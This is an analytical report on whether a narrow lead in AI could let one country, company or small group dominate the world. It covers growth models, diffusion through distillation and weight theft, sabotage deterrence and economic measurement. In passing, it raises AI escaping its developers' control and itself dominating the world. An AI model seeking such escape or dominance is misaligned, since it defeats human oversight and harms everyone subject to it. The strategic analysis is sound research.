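Suppose two economies of 60 and 40 units neither trade nor copy each other, and k is set so that the larger one starts out growing at 3.3 per cent a year and the smaller at 2.2 per cent. After 15 years they produce 120 and 60 units, and the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60 to 67 per cent. After 27 years they produce 600 and 100, and its share is 86 per cent. Under the formula, the larger economy's output approaches infinity in the thirtieth year. No real economy could grow that much, but the leader needs only a few more years of faster growth than its rival.

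Trade makes this harder because if all the countries outside the United States traded with one another, they would together be the larger economy and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or group of allies needs more than half of world output at the start. He thinks AI could raise the United States above that level, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already have more than half. But no country makes everything it needs, and the semiconductor supply chain runs through so many countries that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Davidson suggests that a leader would withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

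Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle. Followers can grow quickly by adopting what the leader has already invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, well-coordinated government effort against the wishes of the country's own companies. Davidson thinks an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power, might make that effort, but he is unsure whether it would succeed.

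A single company would find it much harder. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its machines could copy themselves every month, it would own more than the rest of the world combined after nine months. Davidson estimated that this doubling would take about a year in the period just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years and would have to keep its monopoly throughout. He later came to see faster doubling as more plausible if a burst of improvement in AI software came first.

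### The RAND model

Sytsma uses a more detailed model to find out when a temporary lead in AGI becomes a lasting economic one. The model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a following one in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much computing hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI further, and higher income pays for more hardware. The follower narrows the gaps by copying the leader and investing to catch up.

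When hardware is plentiful, two equations describe most of what happens after the initial head start has faded:

- yearly change in the quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap
- yearly change in the use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

If a and d are negative, each gap would shrink by itself. The gaps can still grow if b × c is greater than a × d, because each gap then widens the other faster than copying closes it. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2 and b and c are both 0.9, so the leader pulls away because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. In another, the follower catches up because a and d are both −0.25, while b is only 0.05 and c is 0.1. If a is positive, the AI gap widens by itself, as it might if AI did most of the work of improving AI.

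Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma drew 4,000 random combinations from wide ranges and ran each for 20 years. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. In about 51 per cent of the runs, the income gap reached his threshold of 100-fold, which two equal economies would reach in 20 years if one grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other. In another 28 per cent, the gap was widening more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer by the end. The gap closed in the remaining 21 per cent. Runs with longer head starts reached the threshold more often. The share was between 39 and 46 per cent with three months, depending on how quickly investment responded, and between 58 and 62 per cent with 24 months.

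The 51 per cent is the share of Sytsma's parameter combinations that led to a 100-fold gap, not an estimate of how likely economic dominance is. Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 had a positive value of a, which means that AI progress reinforces itself. Sytsma varied a from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five in eight of all his combinations made that assumption. Roughly 78 per cent of those led to a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the rest. This is a mixed result for people who think power comes from a broad economy. Wide use of AI and reinvested income could produce overwhelming dominance without self-reinforcing AI, but they seldom did so within 20 years. Most of the extreme gaps involved AI speeding up AI research, which is the same process that believers in a narrow lead rely on.

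The model also cannot show what happens when AI transforms only a few sectors, because each economy in it makes a single good and AGI can do any work that people do. The Baumol effect cannot arise, since there is no slow-improving sector, such as haircutting, to hold back overall growth. A country that gains a lead in AI therefore soon leads across the whole economy.

Sytsma does not claim that a country 100 times richer than its rival could tell that rival what to do. He says that depends on institutions, deterrence and government choices. The American economy is already several hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, though this is partly because China protects North Korea.

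## The case that rivals will catch up or intervene

A lead in AI matters only if it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. Some people doubt that any lead would last that long, for two reasons. First, rivals may catch up, because new technology spreads through trade, publication, imitation, espionage and independent discovery (diffusion). Second, a rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind could sabotage or attack the leader's AI projects while it still could.

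Rivals can catch up without any special decision, because companies copy good products anyway, but preventive action requires a government to notice the danger, believe it is real and accept the risk of war.

### How far behind the rivals are

American companies have built all the most capable AI models since 2023. Using a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months behind the best closed models in the first months of 2026.

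Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary a lot by model. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), overstated that result.

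By December the gap between the best American and Chinese models looked wide again. The entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *Why are American large models ahead again?*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. Two months earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Much of the change may come from a revision of the index in late October, which added harder software and research tasks and more unpublished questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new tests are better because they measure whether an AI can do long, difficult work. If he is right, the older rankings made the Chinese models look closer than they were.

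A narrow lead depends on the gap in strategic fields, which can be much larger than the average gap. Kimi K3 did well on general rankings, but British and American government testers found it far behind on hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

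These figures compare only models that developers have released or let outsiders test. A company that keeps its best model to itself could be further ahead than the figures show.

Rivals also benefit from arriving late, because the cost of a given capability is falling 13-fold a year. A rival seven months behind would pay less than a quarter of what the leader first paid. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found even steeper falls in some cases. The closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per hacking task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The difference was much smaller for a second pair of models, released four months apart, which cost $15.17 and $6.12 per task. The comparison covers only tasks that both models in a pair always solved, and it excludes the cost of training.

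As costs fall, many more states and companies can afford last year's capabilities. Falling costs do less to help a rival match the leader's newest model, because the leader's costs are falling too and it can use the savings to run more copies.

### How capabilities spread

Every rival can get a published paper or downloadable model on the day it is released, and staff who change employers take with them practical knowledge that papers leave out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that researchers still move between leading laboratories and between countries, and that developers still publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many advanced models. They take this as evidence that no all-out race has begun. A government determined to protect its lead could restrict researchers' movement and the release of weights, though Britain tried to keep its machinery and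 skilled workers at home during the Industrial Revolution and failed.

Rivals can also imitate a model by asking it questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

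American companies have since made distillation harder, and the effects give some indication of how much it helped. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of a new flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. These reports partly support Washington's view, although new chip limits also threaten delays. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model with a new design that, by its own account, matches models about three or four times its size. So Chinese developers can replace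 some of what they lose with their own ideas.

Stealing a model's weights immediately gives a rival the complete model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach the top level within a few months. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies had told him they were "probably penetrated" by the Chinese Communist Party already. His account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the security ratings. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skilled people to improve it, or the stolen copy would soon be out of date.

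A leader can do least to stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently. Brundage and Werner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. If each improvement costs more than the last, a follower can close a gap for less than the leader has to spend to widen it. The follower's advantage could disappear if AI starts finding better algorithms and each new model makes the next ones easier to find.

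A leader that released nothing would cut off distillation and most of what rivals learn from its publications, but rivals could still steal its work or discover the same things independently. The measured gaps come from a period when companies sold access to models and published many of them, so diffusion is a weaker obstacle for a developer that keeps its AI secret than those gaps suggest.

### When progress speeds up

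Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up leaks and spying, because spies still have to get hired, win people's trust and pass on what they find. Suppose a rival gets every advance six months after the leader. At the normal pace of research, it is six months of progress behind. If research went ten times as fast and the delay stayed at six months, the rival would be five years of normal progress behind.

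The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap would grow from 7 points to 70. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. The gap may already have widened this way on a small scale. In early 2026, the open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed models but scored 8 points lower, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. This is probably because the closed models had been improving unusually fast.

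The argument depends on when the rival speeds up. The table covers one year for both sides, starting with the leader six months ahead. In every row but the first, the leader's research immediately becomes ten times as fast.

| What happens | Gap after a year, in months of normal progress | Rival's delay, in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 6 | 6 months |
| Both speed up at the same time | 6 | 18 days |
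| The rival speeds up when it reaches the level at which the leader did | 60 | 6 months |
| The rival never speeds up | 114 | 11.4 months |

Kokotajlo's argument works in the last two rows. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he admitted that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two AI projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This matches the third row, which assumes that each project makes all its own discoveries. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, a strong wind is in effect pushing both cars. The first car gains a little more distance, but its lead in time shrinks greatly, much as in the second row.

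He concluded that the more widely projects share in the progress, the less likely this effect makes a decisive strategic advantage. He still thought that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start could probably gain one.

Even a growing gap might not be large enough. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would have let one country dominate the rest. If progress were ten to 100 times faster than in that era, he reasoned, a lead of between three years and about four months would be enough. By this standard, a six-month delay at ten times normal speed is much too short, because it amounts to only five years of progress. Research would have to go 60 times as fast for six months to equal 30 years. The comparison is loose, since AI already advances faster than most nineteenth-century technology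 did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if AI improves in many small steps, a leader one step ahead may gain little. It might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.

Whether rivals speed up at the same time as the leader depends largely on whether they can buy the AI that does the research. If the leader uses it only internally, rivals have to build their own or steal the leader's, and the gap can grow before they do. Qi suspects that AI improving AI is one reason American models have pulled ahead again, but harder tests, the chip rules and the crackdown on distillation could also explain their lead.

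Spying might speed up too, and the assumption that it stays at human speed is weaker for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States, partly because it had to produce the nuclear material. A rival that steals a research AI can run it as soon as it has the chips, and can then use it to speed up its own research. AI might also make hacking much faster, though it could strengthen defenders as well.

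### Sabotage as deterrence

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to wreck any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each side expects ruinous retaliation for a nuclear attack. A rival's superintelligence might let it dominate the others, or might escape its control, so every great power has a reason to stop it. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would cost less and fail less often than trying to win the race. If governments expect such attacks, none of them pushes ahead and the attacks aren't needed.

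Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that attacking data centres could stop AI progress for good. An attack on a large data centre delays the project inside it, but researchers elsewhere can keep improving algorithms and chips. Developers might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on smaller or widely scattered groups of computers, which would be harder to find and destroy.

They also question whether sabotage would work on a well-defended target. Few state cyberattacks have had very large effects, even during wars, and a leading AI project could use its own AI to find and fix its security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a superintelligence there, and start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence works only if the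 leaders already believe that rivals will attack. A government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously may not realise it has crossed anyone's red line.

These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace, but some of them do little to make the leader more likely to win. If deterrence fails and missiles destroy the leader's data centres, the harm is terrible, but the leader still loses its lead. The leader would win only if its rivals hesitated or their attacks failed. Rivals would quite likely hesitate if several countries felt threatened, because each would prefer another to take the risk. Kokotajlo has pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful states could usually defeat the strongest one together, but they seldom try.

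The clearest government intervention so far has been against the followers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in other countries. If governments intervene, the leader will therefore probably also use its power to slow its rivals, which could lengthen its lead.

### Whether the race is worth winning

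Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interests. They illustrate the usual case for racing with a game between two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

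With the new numbers, a country gains nothing by racing against one that holds back. But if the other country races, racing too earns it 1 point instead of 0, so racing is never worse and sometimes better. The table therefore doesn't support their conclusion without their further claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They suggest agreements with inspections and penalties to help bring that about. They also allow that a catastrophe such as human extinction could be much worse than losing to a rival, in which case the payoff when both race could fall below 0.

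Another argument that no country would win is that if AI improved itself very quickly, its developers might lose control of it, and no government would then hold the advantage. This is a reason for a state not to race, but it doesn't show that nobody would dominate the world, because the AI itself might.

### Whether rivals would notice

If the economy of the country leading in AI suddenly grew by 30 per cent a year, other governments would be alarmed. If its growth stayed at 2 or 3 per cent, rivals would not get that warning, but it would be late and crude anyway. A government worried about AI would look at the models, chip purchases, data centres, electricity use and reports from its spies.

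How easily a company can hide its lead depends on why the economy is still growing at its usual rate. If the company sells its best AI but slow sectors such as housing and medicine hold back growth, rivals can test the AI or read published test results, as governments already do with Chinese and American models. They would see the lead long before it affected GDP. If the company keeps its best AI to itself, outsiders can't test it, but they might notice that the company had stopped releasing models while its data centres used as much power as before.

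A software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software on the same chips, would be the hardest to detect from outside. It would require no new buildings that satellites could photograph and cause no surge in electricity use. Rivals would need spies, or would have to infer the lead from what the AI did. By the time they were sure, the leader might have pulled ahead by what would normally be several years of progress.

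A hidden lead is less likely to provoke a deliberate attack, but secrecy can also make rivals assume the worst. Under Kokotajlo's *AI 2040* plan, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China would show each other much of their AI research to prevent a race. Inspections could reassure both sides if they found that neither was far ahead, but could give one side a reason to attack if they found that the other was about to pull away.

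Secrecy also limits how a leader can use its lead. To make a rival give in without a fight, the leader has to convince the rival that it would lose, and doing so reveals what the rival should steal or destroy. A leader that keeps its lead secret can still attack by surprise, but the attack has to work the first time.

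## How capability can leap while measured output barely moves

Everyone in this dispute assumes that AI could become vastly better at a few things while the economy grows at about its usual rate. The Baumol effect is the general reason. Simple algebra shows how little total output might rise and which assumptions that result depends on.

### Small gains

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when one sector becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by roughly the gain multiplied by the sector's share:

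growth in total output ≈ sector's share × growth in the sector's productivity

A sector's share is its sales divided by GDP. For a sector that sells only to final customers, this equals its share of spending. If such a sector accounts for 5 per cent of spending and becomes 10 per cent more productive, total output rises by about 0.5 per cent under Hulten's theorem. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which prices reflect what a little more of each product is worth to buyers. It holds only for small gains, because a large gain changes the shares.

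### Large gains

If the sector kept its 5 per cent share of spending however cheap its product became, a million-fold improvement would double total output. The share stays constant if the elasticity of substitution, s, equals 1. This elasticity measures how readily buyers switch between products as prices change. At s = 0.5, if televisions become 10 per cent cheaper relative to haircuts, people buy only about 5 per cent more televisions per haircut, so televisions take a smaller share of their spending.

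Suppose total output Y combines the output of an AI sector, A, with the output of everything else, R:

Y = [c × A^((s−1)/s) + d × R^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here c and d are constants. The AI sector's share of spending, b, equals the first term divided by the sum of both. When s is below 1, the exponent (s−1)/s is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as A grows. If A becomes unlimited while R stays fixed, only the second term remains, which is 1 − b of the original sum. Total output therefore rises by a factor of at most

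(1 − b)^(s/(s−1))

With b = 5 per cent and s = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the factor is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. An unlimited supply of the sector's product would raise total output by only about 5 per cent. Doubling the sector's output would add half of that. If the whole gain arrived over ten years, it would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

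The limit rises steeply as products become better substitutes or the sector's initial share gets larger:

| Sector's share of spending | Maximum gain at s = 0.3 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 2 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 17 per cent |
| One third | 19 per cent | 50 per cent | 238 per cent |

Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to the American economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent at s = 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. They estimate that all the mental work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. Even if AI did that work without limit, output would rise by less than a fifth at s = 0.3.

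Weak links are the tasks that hold back total output. Computing is the obvious precedent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet arrived.

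The formula holds the inputs of every other sector fixed, but a sector with unlimited output would no longer need its workers and equipment, which could move to other sectors. If they were equally useful there, the maximum gain would rise from about 5 to 11 per cent in the 5 per cent example, and from 19 to 78 per cent in the example of mental work at s = 0.3. Lawyers and programmers would need time to become good nurses or builders, so the true figure might be well below 78 per cent for years.

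### When automation keeps spreading

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, produces much faster growth than these ceilings suggest, even though it also has weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between work tasks of about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth in the model can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks.

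The main reason is that the limit on effective labour rises as AI automates more tasks. With 30 per cent of tasks automated and an unlimited supply of AI workers to do them, the economy's effective labour could rise to at most about 2.5 times its original level, assuming that displaced people move to the remaining tasks. Automating another 10 per cent of tasks would raise the limit to about 3.7 times. In GATE, the economy also reinvests its extra output in chips, research and ordinary equipment, which brings further automation sooner.

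Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that displaced workers could not change tasks, that investors were unsure how far automation would go, and that developers captured only part of the benefit of their research. Growth still reached 12 per cent a year with 40 per cent of tasks automated. This is strong evidence that weak links alone need not keep growth at ordinary rates once automation spreads widely.

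However, GATE is a poor guide to timing. Its standard settings produce growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, dozens of times the actual amount. The model counts a task as automated once AI can do it, and leaves out the years that companies may need to change how they work. It also doesn't model robots separately, although many of the remaining tasks are physical.

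Jones and Tonetti's model can also produce rapid growth. In their main scenario, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. But if machines in every industry improved as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth would pass 6 per cent by 2030 and reach 13 per cent by 2040. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow, because automation will come earlier, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

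The disagreement is mainly about how quickly AI will remove weak links, rather than whether they exist. If the same AI can soon do most jobs, the algebra no longer implies low growth.

### New goods and full automation

The economist Philip Trammell has shown that measured growth could slow even if machines did all the work. In his example, people get less satisfaction from each extra unit of an old good, but every unit of a new good is worth the same to them. Their satisfaction is ln(x) + y, where x is the quantity of the old good and y is the quantity of the new one.

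At first only the old good exists, and its production grows by 2 per cent a year. When each person has one unit of it, a breakthrough fully automates production and makes the new good possible. The two goods cost the same, and at this point one more unit of either is worth the same to a buyer. For the next 14 years, productivity in both grows at 30 per cent a year, compounded continuously, until the economy can make 67 times as much as before. People keep buying one unit of the old good and spend everything extra on the new good, so they end up with about 66 units of the new good.

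After that, productivity in making the old good grows by 100 per cent a year and productivity in making the new good stops growing. The old good's share of spending is now 1/67, so GDP grows by 100/67, or about 1.5 per cent a year, which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would be growing by 100 per cent a year, but people would be worse off.

In Trammell's example, as in the Baumol effect, a slow sector takes most of the spending. But the Baumol effect usually concerns existing work that machines cannot yet do well, whereas in his example machines do everything and the slow sector did not exist before the breakthrough.

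GDP in the example grows by 30 per cent a year during the 14 years between the breakthrough and the slowdown, which would be hard to miss, so the example does not show growth staying ordinary throughout. Trammell thinks a longer series of new goods could keep GDP growth slow even though production of each good eventually speeds up, but he does not regard this as a strong reason to expect slow growth. A review of standard models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), found that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically.

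The example is more useful as a warning that GDP can grow slowly while output of one good grows rapidly. If the old good were drones, a country whose GDP grew 1.5 per cent a year could be doubling its drone production every year.

### Investment and output in late 2026

AI spending is now large enough to see in national statistics. By November 2026 the United States was spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and their equipment, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). That is already a larger share than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached.

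Company accounts show a similar pattern. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was 0.6 per cent of American GDP in 2022 and 1.2 per cent in 2025, and the paper puts it at 2.4 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027. These totals include spending abroad and some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will average 3.63 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*.

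Investment in data centres has raised output by much less than the amount spent. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which this investment had followed its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment amounted to 1.3 per cent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The United States imports most of the equipment, and imports do not count towards its GDP. Rising share prices encouraged people to spend more, which brought the combined effect to about 0.6 per cent. Higher interest rates offset some of the boost by discouraging other investment, such as house-building. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment in 2025 gave a large boost to demand and a smaller one to GDP growth.

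Overall growth remains within its normal range. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent.

Furman's estimate covers the demand the boom creates, not what people achieve with AI. He sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) similarly found small effects on total productivity so far, based mostly on evidence available by June. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predated generative AI. Most firms were using AI only lightly or not at all.

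AI has improved far more than one would guess from these figures. OpenAI used AI to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. New models can complete longer and longer software tasks. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold (summarised in Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*).

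A mathematical proof is an extreme example of the gap between ability and output. Even if mathematicians had failed to find it for generations, it adds to GDP roughly what it cost to produce. Engineers might eventually use the result to design better aircraft, but that benefit would appear in GDP only when someone made and sold the aircraft.

### Slow adoption or weak links

The year's events show that AI can improve enormously while growth stays ordinary, at least for a short time. They do not show that the Baumol effect is the cause, because if most firms hardly use AI, its effect on productivity would be small even in an economy without weak links.

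The evidence from prices is mixed. Under the Baumol effect, the product that improves fastest should become cheaper relative to everything else. The price of AI services has fallen this way, but Carollo and colleagues found that software prices had risen, perhaps partly because companies had added AI features. Spending on AI is also growing as a share of the economy, whereas the share of American output that goes to computing has stayed below 5 per cent since the 1980s, which Jones attributes to rapidly falling prices. But much of today's AI spending is investment in future capacity, so its rising share does not rule out a Baumol effect later.

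The two explanations lead to different forecasts of how long a narrow AI lead could coexist with ordinary growth. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, the period may be short, because growth should speed up as firms learn to use existing AI. If weak links are the main obstacle, it could last for decades.

Investors seem to expect much more growth. Wachter and Wachter calculated how productive AI would have to become for companies' spending on it to pay off. Their scenarios imply between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7 per cent over ten years. The higher figures depend on companies having invested wisely, but in the 1990s companies spent heavily on telecoms networks that customers did not need for years.

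Armies may be slow to adopt AI too, as they were with electricity, but a small unit of hackers or weapons researchers could adopt it much faster.

### From output to power

A limit on total output does not by itself limit power. GDP includes restaurant meals and house-building, while a conflict might be decided by one product that accounts for very little spending. In the 5 per cent example, the leader's economy grows by only 5 per cent, but it has an unlimited supply of whatever the AI sector makes. If that is software for breaking into enemy computers, the small rise in GDP is irrelevant to how much damage the leader could do.

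Weak links can even help an attacker. Jones argues that they slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to one link can do great harm. With s = 0.5, the formula used for gains implies that unlimited output from a sector with 5 per cent of spending raises total output by about 5 per cent, while cutting that sector's output by 90 per cent reduces the total by 31 per cent. The actual loss might be smaller or brief, since people would find substitutes and make repairs. Still, an AI that was good only at hacking could damage a rival's economy far more than it could improve its owner's.

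Military power may have weak links too. Suppose AI can do work that accounts for 20 per cent of a military effort, again with s = 0.5. If everything else stays fixed, even unlimited AI makes the effort only 1.25 times as effective. The limit rises to two times if AI can do half of the work, and to five times if it can do 80 per cent. The rest of the work might depend on munitions plants, trained crews and commanders willing to trust a new system. Harming a rival through a cyberattack may require little besides software and access to the target, so AI might do nearly all of that work, but it could do much less of the work of occupying and ruling a country.

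## The Manhattan Project and the American atomic monopoly

People who think a narrow AI lead could be decisive often cite the atomic bomb. The United States built it in about three years through the Manhattan Project, a secret Army programme that took a small share of the country's output. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world in those four years, and it failed to get much of what it wanted from the Soviet Union.

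### What the bomb cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its most expensive year it took 0.4 per cent of American GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending. The service dates that peak to 1946, which looks like a mistake, because the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* shows spending peaking around 1944, when the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day. That is about $915 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of a GDP of roughly $224 billion, so the service's figure for the share of GDP still seems right.

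That is far below the 2.5 per cent of GDP that the United States now spends on AI data centres, and it was modest by wartime standards. The programme to build the B-29, the bomber that dropped the bombs on Japan, cost about $3 billion. A foreign government could not have discovered the project from GDP figures, and most of Congress did not know about it. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to keep paying for it, though they knew almost nothing about its purpose.

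Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the $1.89 billion that the government had spent by the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63 per cent |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21 per cent |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5 per cent |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4 per cent |
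| Other research and development | $70 million | 4 per cent |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2 per cent |
| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | 1 per cent |

About 80 per cent of the money went on plants to make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind used in a uranium bomb. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. Nobody knew which method would work on a large scale, so they built plants for three methods and ended up using the plants in sequence. The first raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.86 per cent, the second to 23 per cent and the third to an average of 84 per cent. Hanford's reactors made plutonium as a separate route to a bomb.

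Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, cost about as much as the whole project spent in one month at its peak. The United States therefore spent most of the money on turning a scientific discovery into a weapon, and much less on the discovery itself. Nearly three-quarters of the total appears to have gone to construction and other one-off costs, which paid for an industry that could keep making bombs after the first three.

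### A small share of a huge economy

The project employed over 125,000 people at its peak. Because turnover was high, about 500,000 people worked on it at some point, almost 1 per cent of the civilian labour force. Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of the country's electricity, according to records cited by Wellerstein, though some popular accounts put the share at a seventh.

The project used a much larger share of a few scarce resources. Wellerstein reports an estimate that in 1943 it was using more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel. Copper was so short that the Treasury lent the project over 14,000 tons of silver to make electrical coils for one of the uranium plants, a substitute that few other governments could have found.

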